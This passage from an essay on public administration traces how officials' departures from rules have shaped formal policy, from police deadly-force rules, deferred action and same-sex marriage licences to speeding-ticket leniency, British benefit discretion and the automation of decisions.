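Frontline officers showed that possession need not lead to arrest. Managers turned a version of that practice into a procedure, first in one borough and then nationally, while politicians decided the timing and changed the drug's classification. Officers seem to have had the least influence on the drafting, since the final rule required a record that many of them had been happy not to make.

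### Police limits on shooting fleeing suspects

American police followed a common-law rule that let them use deadly force to stop any fleeing felon, even one who threatened nobody. The rule dated from a time when most felonies carried the death penalty. A Tennessee statute kept it, allowing an officer who had announced an arrest to use "all the necessary means" if the suspect fled.

On the night of 3 October 1974, Memphis police officer Elton Hymon answered a call about a prowler and saw Edward Garner, a 15-year-old, run across a back yard. Hymon was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed. When Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon fatally shot him in the back of the head. Garner had taken a purse and ten dollars from the house. Tennessee's statute allowed the shot, and so did the police department's policy, which was only slightly stricter.

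Police departments in other cities made the departures that mattered, by forbidding their officers to shoot in some situations where state law allowed it. These policies did not break the law, since the statutes permitted shooting without requiring it. New York's police commissioner, Patrick Murphy, introduced a restrictive policy in 1972. James Fyfe, a criminologist and former New York police lieutenant, later found that officers there fired about 30 percent less often afterwards.

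Garner's father sued, and in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Tennessee statute was unconstitutional as applied to such a suspect. Shooting someone is a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, which requires seizures to be reasonable. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that an officer may use deadly force to prevent an escape only with probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to the officer or others.

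Police policies supported the majority's argument where state laws were less conclusive. White acknowledged that state laws had not moved uniformly, although fewer than half the states still kept the common-law rule. The shift among police departments was much clearer. He cited a report for the International Association of Chiefs of Police which found that only 7.5 percent of departmental and municipal policies explicitly permitted deadly force against any felon, while 86.8 percent explicitly did not. White used these policies to challenge the claim that the common-law rule still reflected accepted practice. He also used them to answer the worry that a stricter rule would cripple law enforcement, since so many departments already worked under one. Several police associations and a group of police chiefs had filed a brief supporting Garner's side.

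Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in dissent, was reluctant to condemn a practice that was accepted when the Bill of Rights was adopted and that many state legislatures still supported. Her objection has merit because a chief may wisely restrict officers without interpreting the Constitution, and a court that relies on such decisions makes a voluntary policy binding on departments that had declined to adopt it.

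That is roughly what happened to Memphis. Later cases have made the obligation less precise. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), a car-chase case, the Supreme Court treated *Garner* as one application of the general reasonableness test, not as a fixed checklist for all deadly force.

Most of this change began with police managers, and judges made it binding nationally. Individual officers may well have held their fire for years before their departments told them to, but the Court relied on written policies, which it could count and could cite much more easily than unwritten restraint.

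### Deferred action in American immigration

For much of the twentieth century, the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) quietly chose not to deport some people who were deportable under American law. It called their cases "nonpriority", and later "deferred action". *The Operations Instructions of the Immigration Service* (Wildes, 1979) describes how a district director, the head of a local office, recommended a case to a regional commissioner on a standard form. Until 1975, the recommendation then went to Washington for review.

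The instruction governing this practice was in the "blue pages" of the officers' manual, which the public could not see. The practice was therefore already a rule inside the agency, and managers approved each exception. People facing deportation generally did not know they could ask for one. It is unclear whether local officers had begun sparing people from deportation before headquarters wrote the instruction.

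The secrecy ended because of John Lennon's deportation case. In the early 1970s the INS was trying to deport him over a 1968 London conviction for possessing cannabis resin. Leon Wildes, who represented Lennon and Yoko Ono, sued for the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Wadhia (2019), a law professor who studies the practice, told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Shoba Sivaprasad Wadhia* that Wildes obtained records of 1,843 cases. Wildes identified five main reasons for approval: youth, old age, mental incompetence, illness, and the separation of a family.

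On 30 April 1975 the INS moved a revised instruction into the public part of its manual. A government lawyer had urged it to do so because the programme was already public knowledge. The instruction told district directors to consider five factors:

- advanced or tender age
- years spent in the United States
- a physical or mental condition that required care there
- the effect of deportation on family in the country
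- recent conduct, including any criminal activity.

The list is similar to the reasons Wildes found in the files, but not identical. It adds length of residence, and its last factor could count against a person as easily as in their favor. Officials' past decisions and the published rule were related, but nobody could have worked out either one exactly from the other.

Lennon himself hardly needed the new rule. The New York district director recommended him for nonpriority treatment on 16 September 1975, and the regional commissioner agreed a week later. Soon after, a federal appeal court overturned the finding that made him deportable.

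#### Was the instruction binding?

Once the secret instruction was published, the INS could no longer avoid the question of whether it had to apply the criteria to a person who met them. The INS maintained that the instruction was for its own convenience and gave nobody any rights. The federal appeal courts gave different answers. Each covers a group of states, and they can disagree until the Supreme Court settles a point.

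The Fifth Circuit largely accepted the agency's view in *Soon Bok Yoon v. INS* (1976). It held that the INS could create such a category for its own convenience without taking applications, and did not have to tell people in deportation proceedings that it existed. In *Vergel v. INS*, decided the same year, the Eighth Circuit upheld a woman's deportation order but delayed it for 90 days so that she could ask the district director for deferred action. Her deportation would have caused severe hardship to her and to an invalid child. The court did not rule on whether the instruction was binding, but it treated deferred action as something a person could request.

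The Ninth Circuit went furthest in *Nicholas v. INS* (1979). It noted that humanitarian factors were the only basis for relief, that under the instruction the director "shall recommend" suitable cases, and that approval could postpone deportation indefinitely. It concluded that the instruction conferred a substantive benefit, much as a statute would. Judges could therefore overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or departed from the agency's normal practice without good reason.

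Nicholas still lost. He had to show what the norm was before he could prove that the director had departed from it, and his only evidence was Wildes's study of the released files. The court rejected the study because Wildes had seen only approvals. If 50 seriously ill people had received deferred action, for example, a judge could not tell from their files whether another 500 equally ill people had been refused.

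Evidence about refusals emerged too late for Nicholas, when Lennon's lawyers obtained every recommendation rejected in the agency's Northeastern region between May and November 1976. None had been rejected on its merits. In each case the regional commissioner had replied that deferred action was unnecessary because something else had already halted the deportation or other relief was available. This suggests that regional review was lenient once a director had made a recommendation, but it does not show how many people directors had declined to recommend. Wildes also believed that the INS kept records of rejected cases for only six months, so a later applicant would have struggled to gather similar evidence. He was not a neutral observer, having brought the Lennon litigation, but the gap in the evidence is plain from the court's own reasoning.

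A few years after a court had treated its practice as binding, the INS rewrote the instruction in 1981 to describe deferred action as an administrative choice and "in no way an entitlement". The Ninth Circuit accepted in *Romeiro de Silva v. Smith* (1985) that the revised wording gave applicants no substantive benefit, so the agency had regained its discretion.

A similar dispute over "voluntary departure" ended differently. In New York, the INS routinely let certain people with close family ties stay while they waited for visas. In 1972 Congressman Peter Rodino advised the agency to stop, because his subcommittee had heard that unauthorised workers were harming the job market. A directive in April 1973 largely ended the practice. The Second Circuit upheld the change in *Noel v. Chapman* (1975), treating the directive as a general statement of policy that required no public consultation.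 In *Parco v. Morris* (1977), which concerned professionals with approved visa petitions, a Pennsylvania federal court held that the same directive was a rule and that the INS should have given public notice before adopting it. The agency then put the provision through the required procedure and published it as a regulation, so its attempt to end a local practice had helped turn that practice into a formal rule.

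#### From individual cases to DACA

Deferred action remained obscure for decades after its publication. *Sharing Secrets* (Wadhia, 2012) described it as, in practice, a secret programme that only elite lawyers and advocates could access. The Department of Homeland Security, which had taken over from the INS, had no application form for it, offered no appeal against refusal, and kept no public record of approvals. Someone trying to prove in 2012 that a norm existed would have faced much the same problem as Nicholas.

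That June, President Barack Obama's administration announced Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). It was open to people who had entered the country before age 16, had lived there since June 2007 and met other conditions. It had a form, published criteria and a route to a work permit, and more than 800,000 people eventually received it. The legal tool was the old one, but senior politicians expanded its use, rather than local officers doing so case by case until the agency adopted the practice. They applied a power built on individual hardship to a large class of people after Congress had failed to legislate for them.

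The first Trump administration tried to end DACA, but the Supreme Court blocked the attempt in 2020 because the government had not adequately explained its decision. The Biden administration turned the programme into a formal regulation in 2022. In January 2025 the Fifth Circuit held that the regulation's provisions on work permits were unlawful, but it limited its order to Texas and left the protection from deportation in place.

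The older, individual form of deferred action has been insecure too. Wadhia gave her 2019 testimony at a hearing on the government's apparent withdrawal of deferred action from critically ill children, which it soon reversed. She points out that deferred action has a legal footing because statutes and regulations mention it. But Congress has not enacted general criteria for who should receive it. In 2026, people who rely on it still depend on what the administration will grant and the courts allow.

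Throughout, local officials chose whom to put forward and managers controlled the rule. A lawsuit made the rule public, but neither Lennon's case nor Nicholas's made it permanently binding. Top government officials created DACA, and frontline officers contributed little more than a precedent.

### Marriage licences for same-sex couples

A clerk cannot easily hide having issued a marriage licence, because the couple need the document to marry. The clerks in these cases also headed their offices or acted for a mayor, so they were more senior than most frontline officials. Their deviations were visible, a condition that helps deviations lead to change, but none of the clerks changed the rule directly.

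#### Boulder, 1975

Clela Rorex had been the elected clerk of Boulder County, Colorado, for less than three months when two men asked her for a marriage licence after a clerk elsewhere in the state had turned them away. Rorex consulted an assistant district attorney, who advised that Colorado law did not specifically prohibit the marriage, and she issued the licence on 26 March 1975. Given that advice, she was interpreting an unclear statute rather than deviating from it. She issued six licences to same-sex couples and stopped after the state's attorney general took the opposite view.

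One of the licences went to Richard Adams, an American, and Anthony Sullivan, an Australian, who used it to seek residence for Sullivan as Adams's spouse. The INS refused in a letter that contained a slur. In *Adams v. Howerton* (1982) the Ninth Circuit ruled against the couple because Congress had meant "spouse" in immigration law to cover only opposite-sex marriages. It left open whether the marriage was valid in Colorado. Immigration officials granted Sullivan residence in April 2016, more than three years after Adams died.

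The licences allowed the couple to bring a case, but the court ruled against them. Same-sex marriage became legal throughout Colorado only in 2014, after a new series of federal lawsuits. Rorex's decision was an early sign of what some officials thought fair, but there is no clear link between it and the later rule.

#### San Francisco, 2004

In February 2004, San Francisco's mayor, Gavin Newsom, asked the county clerk to change the marriage licence forms. He believed that California's law defining marriage as a union between a man and a woman violated the state constitution. Over the next month the city issued about 4,000 licences to same-sex couples, until the California Supreme Court ordered it to stop on 11 March.

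That August, in *Lockyer v. City and County of San Francisco*, the court held that local officials had no authority to disregard a marriage statute on the basis of their own view that it was unconstitutional. It also declared the marriages void from the beginning. The court did not decide whether the statute was constitutional, but said the officials could have tested this by refusing a licence and letting the couple sue. Campaigners had used that route against California's ban on interracial marriage, which the same court struck down in 1948 after a clerk turned a couple away.

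The city and several couples then sued over the statute itself, and in 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled for them, four to three, in *In re Marriage Cases*. That November, voters amended the state constitution to stop further same-sex marriages, and these resumed only in 2013, after a federal lawsuit. The 2004 licences had made the dispute urgent and produced people willing to litigate it. But the licences themselves had no lasting legal effect, and couples who had received them had to marry again in 2008 if they wanted a valid marriage.

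#### Montgomery County, 2013

As the elected register of wills in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, D. Bruce Hanes was responsible for marriage licences. State law had expressly limited marriage to a man and a woman since 1996. In July 2013, soon after Pennsylvania's attorney general announced that she would not defend the law in court, Hanes began issuing licences to same-sex couples, and he issued 174 in all.

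The state's health department went to court to stop Hanes. In September the Commonwealth Court ordered him to obey the marriage law unless the legislature repealed it or a court with the power to do so set it aside. The judge did not decide whether the 174 licences were valid. As in California, the ruling was about who may declare a law unconstitutional, and would have applied equally to a clerk who wanted to restrict marriage further.

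A federal judge struck down Pennsylvania's ban eight months later, in May 2014, in a different case, *Whitewood v. Wolf*. The judge held that the ban violated the US Constitution, and the governor chose not to appeal. The plaintiffs had filed their suit on 9 July 2013, about two weeks before Hanes issued his first licence, so his deviation cannot have prompted the suit.

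## How often do deviations improve rules, and for whom?

Researchers cannot tell from the best-known cases how often deviations succeed. They can trace cannabis warnings and deferred action because managers eventually wrote those practices down. An officer who tries something similar and is reprimanded, or who keeps it quiet until retirement, will probably leave no record of the attempt. A success rate would have to include these failures and hidden deviations. The court in *Nicholas v. INS* raised a similar objection to a study based only on approved files.

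None of the research described so far fills this gap. The selected cases studied by Gofen and by Aviv and colleagues could look the same whether one deviation in five succeeded or one in five thousand. Even with a reliable success rate, we would not know whether the new rules were better than the old ones.

### Problems that nurses fix but do not report

The closest thing to a count comes from hospitals, where researchers watched people work instead of starting from successful reforms. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and counted 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as a nurse forgetting to give a patient any medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems that interrupted a nurse's work, such as missing supplies, broken equipment or an ordinary meal arriving for a patient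 with diabetes.

The nurses were good at coping. One who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took some from another unit and brought back extra sets for her colleagues. In 93 percent of the problems, nurses got what they needed and did nothing further. They drew attention to the cause in only 7 percent, or about a dozen cases, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted brief mentions to someone responsible. In one of these cases, a nurse rang the intensive care manager, said she didn't want to get anyone in trouble, and explained that a new colleague had wrongly left a specialised bed on her ward.

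Lack of time explains much of this silence. The nurses' average task took two minutes. In the Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem*, Tucker describes even a two-minute call about a problem as a deliberate trade-off whose effect a nurse would feel by the end of the shift. Most of the nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed also believed their manager expected them to deal with disruptions alone, and many were proud that they could.

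Each successful fix hides the underlying fault. The laundry keeps delivering too little linen because nobody has reported the shortage. The other unit may run short later, and its staff won't know why. A manager who hears no complaints may conclude that supplies are adequate. Coping with such failures took an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which left nurses even less time to report them.

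Like nurses, caseworkers work under time pressure, with a person in front of them who needs help, and rely on departments they don't control. Tucker and Edmondson also compare nursing with police work and teaching. But caseworkers may report their workarounds even less often than nurses do, because an official who enters a false claim date has something to hide, and a nurse who borrows linen usually doesn't. Misfit cases are also easier to overlook than missing supplies. A nurse can't make a bed without sheets, but an official can apply a bad rule, refuse the claim and close the file without interruption.

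Other differences point the other way, since claimants can appeal and casework leaves files that an auditor can check. The 7 percent is therefore a poor guide to the reporting rate in a benefits office. It also doesn't measure how often deviations succeed, because most of the nurses' fixes broke no rule and Tucker and Edmondson did not count how many reports led to a lasting improvement. Still, the low figure is unlikely to reflect unusually poor staff, because they mostly picked hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing.

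### Lenient speeding tickets in Florida

In Florida, a driver ticketed for going 10 mph over the speed limit pays about $75 more than one ticketed for 9 mph over. Highway patrol officers often stop someone for a higher speed and write 9 mph over on the ticket. The Florida Highway Patrol's *Enforcement Policy* (1996) gives them "appropriate latitude" over the type of enforcement action, and they can let a driver off with a warning. Recording a false speed is harder to justify as part of that discretion, because the fine depends by law on how fast the driver was going. The officer is deviating from the rule while appearing to apply it.

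This can be detected only by looking at many tickets together. In *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), the economists Goncalves and Mello studied tickets the patrol issued between 2005 and 2015. Their summary for Econofact, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), reports that more than 30 percent were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, while fewer than 1 percent were for 8 or 10. Drivers' behaviour cannot explain the pattern, because about a third of officers wrote almost no tickets for 9 mph over.

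White drivers benefited more often. Officers wrote 9 mph over on 34 percent of white drivers' tickets and 25 percent of minority (Black or Hispanic) drivers' tickets. Minority drivers might have been going faster, and discounted tickets do not record the true speed. Goncalves and Mello therefore used strict officers, who never gave discounts, as a benchmark. If those officers wrote down the speeds they saw on the radar, their tickets show how fast each group was driving. The researchers compared the racial gap on lenient officers' tickets with the gap on strict officers' tickets, allowing for place and time. Any remaining difference should come from how the lenient officers treated the two groups.

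This works only if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. An earlier version of *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2018) found that they did. Within the same place and time, a driver's characteristics did not predict whether the officer was strict or lenient. Minority drivers had been going about 1 mph faster on average, too little to account for the gap. Dartmouth's *Racial Bias in Policing* (2021) summarises the published results, which cover more than 2.1 million tickets and 1,851 officers, and attributes 82 percent of the gap to discrimination.

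Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42 percent of officers discriminated against minority drivers. The most biased tenth were at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a discount to a white driver than to a minority driver. Minority drivers also received fewer discounts because the strictest officers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers. In their simulations, removing the most biased 5 percent of officers barely narrowed the gap between white and minority drivers, while moving lenient officers to those counties closed 91 percent of it. In practice, officers might become stricter after such a move.

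The ticket data omit drivers who were let off with a warning. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) partly avoids this problem by using location data from 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride service Lyft. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. Lyft drivers may not be typical, but the result suggests the unequal treatment begins before an officer decides what speed to write down.

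Leniency might still be good if the full fines were pointlessly harsh, which depends partly on whether larger fines deter reoffending. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this by comparing drivers stopped by stricter and more lenient officers on the same beats and shifts. An extra $125 on the fine reduced a driver's chance of getting another traffic ticket within a year by 1.6 percentage points. Goncalves and Mello estimate that reoffending would fall by 2.2 percent if officers stopped giving discounts.

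About half of that effect comes from officers' choice of whom to spare. They gave full fines to drivers who were more likely to reoffend, but the drivers they let off would have responded more to a higher fine. Goncalves and Mello's evidence suggests that this practice makes the speeding law less effective at its main purpose and that its benefits go disproportionately to white drivers. They take no firm position on whether it is harmful overall, and many people would think it fair to punish the worst drivers hardest. They do not report in either of their studies that the practice led Florida to revise its fines.

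### Deviations that hurt people

Leniency can also put other people at risk. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller investigated how state troopers treated drivers who produced a "courtesy card" from a law enforcement officer or named one as a friend or relative. Troopers were very considerate to these drivers, even after stopping them for driving at more than 100 mph or on suspicion of drunk driving. The most serious consequence in these stops was a trooper saying he had left a voicemail for the officer concerned. These favours are close to corruption, since the trooper's reason for leniency has little to do with the driving.

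Officials can also depart from a rule by giving people less than it allows. *Individualised justice* (Lister, 1972) reports interviews with 18 tenants in one building in Southwark, south London, who were claiming supplementary benefit, then Britain's means-tested safety net. Officials could add a one-off payment for an exceptional need, and they had instructions to pay special attention to clothing for people who had lived on benefit for some time. Most of the tenants had done so or were at particular risk of hardship, for instance as single parents. One mother of two had applied for these payments five or six times in four years and had received £2 for curtains.

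Many tenants wrongly believed the law allowed only one such payment every six months. Some thought they could not or should not appeal, and others were afraid to because officials "might take away what they'd already given you". None had ever appealed against a refusal.

In the earlier numerical example, strict application of the rule produced at least some appeals. An official who discourages people from appealing as well as from claiming leaves the agency with even less evidence. A wrongly refused claimant may go home without appealing, and the office's figures will show one fewer payment.

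Lister's evidence comes from tenants' own accounts in a single building, so it cannot show how common this was. Benefits also went unclaimed for reasons other than obstructive officials. Bradshaw (1979), in *Legalism and discretion*, notes that many people did not know their rights and that the design of the service put others off. The Southwark interviews do show that frontline discretion can work against the people who know the rules least, who are also the least likely to challenge it.

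Managers can turn a restrictive attitude into written guidance too. Bradshaw describes an act of Parliament that required local authorities to help disabled people in need. Two associations of local authorities responded with a circular on who should get a telephone. It recommended providing one to a person only if they could not leave home, were at risk when alone, had no friend or relative within reach, could not afford it and had someone to ring, among other conditions. The act's sponsor called the circular a blueprint for evading the law.

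### Individual judgement or fixed entitlements

The British dispute over what to do about such discretion centred on supplementary benefit. Richard Titmuss, a scholar of social policy, defended officials' judgement in a 1971 article. He had a stake in the dispute as vice-chairman of the Supplementary Benefits Commission, which ran the scheme. He argued that a system of universal rights can be precise and inflexible only if it contains some "flexible individualised justice" for people whose circumstances it does not foresee. He knew that officials could misuse this power, and wrote that many means-tested programmes were designed to keep people out. He thought the task was to find the right balance between fixed rules and discretion.

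Welfare-rights campaigners wanted claimants to have fixed entitlements that they could look up and enforce. A claimant with a right to a winter coat can demand one instead of relying on an official's discretion, which means asking for a favour and perhaps having to appear deserving. Lister objected that supplementary benefit did not cover even ordinary needs, so people relied on the goodwill of junior officials for basics such as shoes and bedding. Those officials worked from instructions that the Official Secrets Act kept from claimants.

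The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Titmuss's argument is strongest for rare and unpredictable needs, whereas the Southwark tenants were short of underwear and blankets, which an agency can easily predict people will need. But fixed entitlements do not cover every case. Bradshaw quotes Olive Stevenson's warning that a claimant may suffer a new kind of injustice when he finds that "there is no rule to fit his own case".

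In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American law professor Kenneth Culp Davis proposed a way to turn individual decisions into rules. He argued that agencies should eliminate unnecessary discretion and should limit, guide and check the rest. When officials face a question that no rule covers, the agency should announce its decision as a rule for later cases. The rule need not state a broad principle, so the agency can address one situation at a time. Davis distrusted leniency as much as harshness, because "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate".

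If agencies did this routinely, a useful practice could become a rule without a lawsuit or a sympathetic manager. In Florida, for instance, a published rule could reserve the lower fine for drivers with no recent offences. Everyone else could also check officers against that rule, provided that officers recorded the true speed.

In a review of *Discretionary Justice*, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) objected that Davis offered no before-and-after evidence that such a change reduced injustice. More detailed rules can give officials more choices about which rule to apply, and agencies can avoid openness by moving the real decision into private meetings. Reiss also criticised Davis for concentrating on justice to individuals, since discrimination may be visible only across a group. In the case of the Florida tickets, a minority driver who pays the full fine has received exactly what the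 law prescribes, and the unfairness is visible only in a comparison with thousands of other drivers.

### Britain's supplementary benefit payments

Supplementary benefit provides a partial test of these ideas, because its managers repeatedly tried to replace discretion with standard payments. Parliament set basic weekly rates for normal living costs. Officials could add a weekly amount for continuing needs such as heating or a special diet, or make a one-off payment for something like bedding. Managers had tried to discourage these extras since the scheme's predecessor, National Assistance, began in 1948, but by 1965 more than a million claimants were receiving a weekly addition.

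In 1966 the government gave pensioners and most other long-term claimants a standard increase about equal to the average discretionary addition, which is roughly what Davis would later recommend. The figures below come from *"Proportional" vs. "Creative" Justice* (Handler, 1980), an American legal scholar's study of the scheme.

| Year | Claimants with a weekly addition | One-off payments during the year |
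|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,157,000 | 345,000 |
| 1967 | 594,000 | 386,000 |
| 1976 | 1,431,000 | 1,114,000 |

The number of weekly additions halved and then rose above its old level, until almost half of all claimants had one. Growth in the number of claimants explains little of the later increase. Between 1968 and 1976, the number of claimants rose by 11 percent, while one-off payments rose by 137 percent. Other possible causes Handler mentions include rising unemployment and campaigners who told people what they could ask for.

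Detailed criteria helped raise the number of heating additions from 143,000 in 1968 to about 1.5 million in 1978. The Commission set fixed weekly sums, such as 70p for someone with chronic bronchitis and £1.40 for someone who could not leave home unaided. Staff told its inspectors that the facts were usually clear and the needs genuine. The number also rose because the Commission had relaxed the criteria and made an effort to reach pensioners, who received 86 percent of the additions. The Child Poverty Action Group complained that far fewer went to disabled people and to mothers with young children. The rules thus worked best for people whose needs they described most simply, and less well for mothers, who usually had to show that their home was hard to heat, the most difficult condition to meet.

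One-off payments were more contentious. At least half were for clothing and footwear, which the basic rates were supposed to cover. Offices normally recorded only the payments they made, so when the inspectors studied 24 local offices, they had to ask staff to list the requests they refused. Officials seldom consulted the guidelines and relied on experience or colleagues. Many felt more sympathy for elderly people and parents of young children than for the unemployed. They also said they gave way to people who complained, so the system rewarded those who "shouted the loudest".

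Even so, the inspectors disagreed with very few of the individual decisions they checked, but they doubted that officials in the same office shared a common standard. An agency can make mostly defensible decisions and still treat similar people differently, because a test as loose as "reasonable in all the circumstances" can support either a payment or a refusal.

Everyone could see the pattern in a million payments a year, but they disagreed about its cause, what was wrong with the rules, and who should pay for a change. The Child Poverty Action Group took the demand for clothing as proof that the basic rates were too low. Many officials thought that some claimants budgeted badly, since most managed without asking for more. The Commission accepted that the rates were low, but believed that the public would not tolerate benefits close to the wages of low-paid workers.

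David Donnison, the Commission's chairman, argued that a scheme supporting about five million people had to put uniform treatment ahead of individual judgement. The Child Poverty Action Group agreed that common needs should become clear entitlements and that some discretion should remain for emergencies, but it opposed cutting the extra payments unless the basic rates went up. A government review in 1978 recommended putting the criteria into regulations at no overall cost, and ministers took the same approach. In 1980 regulations replaced the discretionary payments.

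The reform dealt with the complaint about secret instructions more directly than with the complaint about money. Claimants could now read the rules, but the government planned no general increase in the basic rates and accepted that some people would lose out. Critics predicted that whenever prices rose faster than the rates, exceptional needs would become common again and officials would find ways to meet them. Handler, who wrote before the regulations took effect, expected the same, based on what had happened after 1948 and 1966. Unlike most British commentators, Handler did not consider the repeated reforms failures, because a safety net has to respond when people's needs change.

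## Where does discretion go when a decision is automated?

When an agency automates a decision, much of the discretion officials had over individual cases passes to the people who design the system. These designers decide what vague words in the rule mean, which records to use as evidence, and which cases a person will review. Officials usually keep some discretion, mainly over the facts they enter and the cases the software cannot process.

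### From case managers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this shift in the Netherlands in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They distinguish three kinds of public agency by how much of the work a computer does. In the most automated, the "system-level bureaucracy", a computer decides individual cases, and people design and maintain the system.

| Kind of agency | Who handles an individual case | Key staff | Discretion the law leaves to officials |
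|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Officials | Case managers | Ample |
| Screen-level | Officials and a computer | Production managers | Little |
| System-level | A computer, unless someone objects | System designers | None |

Dutch student grants went through all three stages. The officials who first awarded them knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department occasionally saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

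The department installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it. A standard decision letter, for example, needs a fixed list of possible reasons, and once an agency has that list, it knows exactly what information to collect. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. From that point staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. A person considered an application only if the student formally objected. Later, students began to enter the information themselves, so the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

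Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver go with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a central computer system. Cameras photographed number plates, and a collection agency's computers turned the data into fines. The fine for driving 15 km/h too fast was now the same whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine, but the new law did not allow this. Legislators as well as software designers had therefore removed discretion, by rewriting the law in a form that a computer could apply.

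Bovens and Zouridis did not regard all of this as a loss, because a computer cannot look out of the window to check for an applicant's car, as an official could. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete, because officials then relied too much on the software. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level agency may therefore be the worst of the three types.

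Their argument covers only what they call "decision-making factories", large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They leave open whether it extends to teaching, nursing or policing. Rules with an if/then structure are the easiest to code. For example, software can apply the British limit on backdating Universal Credit using only a date and a maximum period. But the same regulation also requires a decision on whether a claimant "could not reasonably have been expected" to claim sooner, which can't be determined from dates alone.

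### Who gained discretion after 2002

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, added two newer Dutch cases. When a child is born, the municipality registers the birth and sends the details to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application for child benefit. In a standard case the parents only have to check it. In 2014 the computer decided 77 percent of these cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because a family had links abroad and the agency lacked the data. In the second case, the tax authority's computers decided about 90 percent of 11 million tax returns a year.

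These percentages understate the designers' influence, because the designers also determined which cases reached an official. The tax authority used a set of fraud-risk rules to select returns for a person to examine. An official might have real discretion over one of those returns but none over the millions the computer had already settled.

Designers also choose which data to use. A decision on a tax return establishes the person's official income, and other agencies use that figure for means-tested payments. Agencies sometimes reuse data even when their definitions differ, if the meanings are close enough. Whoever decides that two definitions of income are close enough affects who gets paid, although the decision may look purely technical.

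Zouridis and colleagues found that software developers had gained discretion since 2002. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers worked in a separate building and was free to think up new applications, which managers accepted or refused. Data analysts had also become influential. They looked for patterns that could show, for example, which debts were worth pursuing or which taxpayers needed fewer checks. Formal authority stayed with ministers and senior managers. Developers and analysts thus resemble Lipsky's frontline officials, who made policy through their daily work without formal power to do so. Researchers still know little about how closely managers examine what developers propose.

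### An experiment with speed limits

A speed limit seems like the easiest kind of rule to automate, because a car is either over the limit or not. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented at a Stanford robotics conference in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this by asking 52 programmers to write software that would detect violations and issue mock tickets. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the programmers worked separately and that the data came from one hour-long commute. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by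 hand.

One group had to write programs that implemented the letter of the law, and another had to implement its intent. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, reports results for the first two groups. The letter-of-the-law programs issued 498.33 tickets on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the programs differed) of 453.42. The intent programs issued 1.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.68.

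The driving was identical, so the gap came from the programmers' choices. The two groups differed in many ways, including:

- whether their software ticketed minor infractions
- how far they gave the driver the benefit of the doubt about sensor error
- whether they counted a cluster of high readings as one violation or several
- whether they required a minimum time between tickets.

Suppose a sensor reads a car's speed every second, and the car stays 3 mph over the limit for five minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 300 tickets. A program that treats consecutive readings as a single offence issues one, and a program with a 5 mph tolerance issues none. Lawmakers had little reason to choose between these results when they wrote speeding laws, because an officer with a radar gun normally stops the car and writes one ticket.

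The standard deviations suggest that the instruction to be strict left much open to interpretation. In the letter group, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average. This would happen, for example, if about half the programs issued a ticket for nearly every high reading and the others issued only a few. In the intent group, the standard deviation is nearly four times the average, so most programs must have issued few tickets or none while at least one issued many more.

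The experiment shows that "apply the rule strictly" is an incomplete instruction, even for a rule that consists mostly of a number. It does not show how much working enforcement systems differ, because the students had no legal training and worked on one commute, and a real agency would presumably notice if its software sent a driver hundreds of fines. Shay and colleagues recommended a written specification and rigorous testing. This would make the software more predictable, but the people writing the specification would have to make the same choices.

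Some of those choices depend on facts that a programmer could not learn from the law. On hilly roads, the test car went over the speed limit even with its cruise control set to it, which is a good reason to allow a small tolerance. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) reports that red-light cameras often have a similar allowance, a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Every driver at such a junction gets the same grace period, whereas Florida's highway patrol officers gave speeding discounts to white drivers more often than to minority drivers.

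Zouridis and colleagues expected AI to replace software engineers and data analysts in turn. An AI system that turned a speeding law into code would still have to determine how many offences five minutes of speeding counts as, unless someone had already specified the number.

### What officials keep

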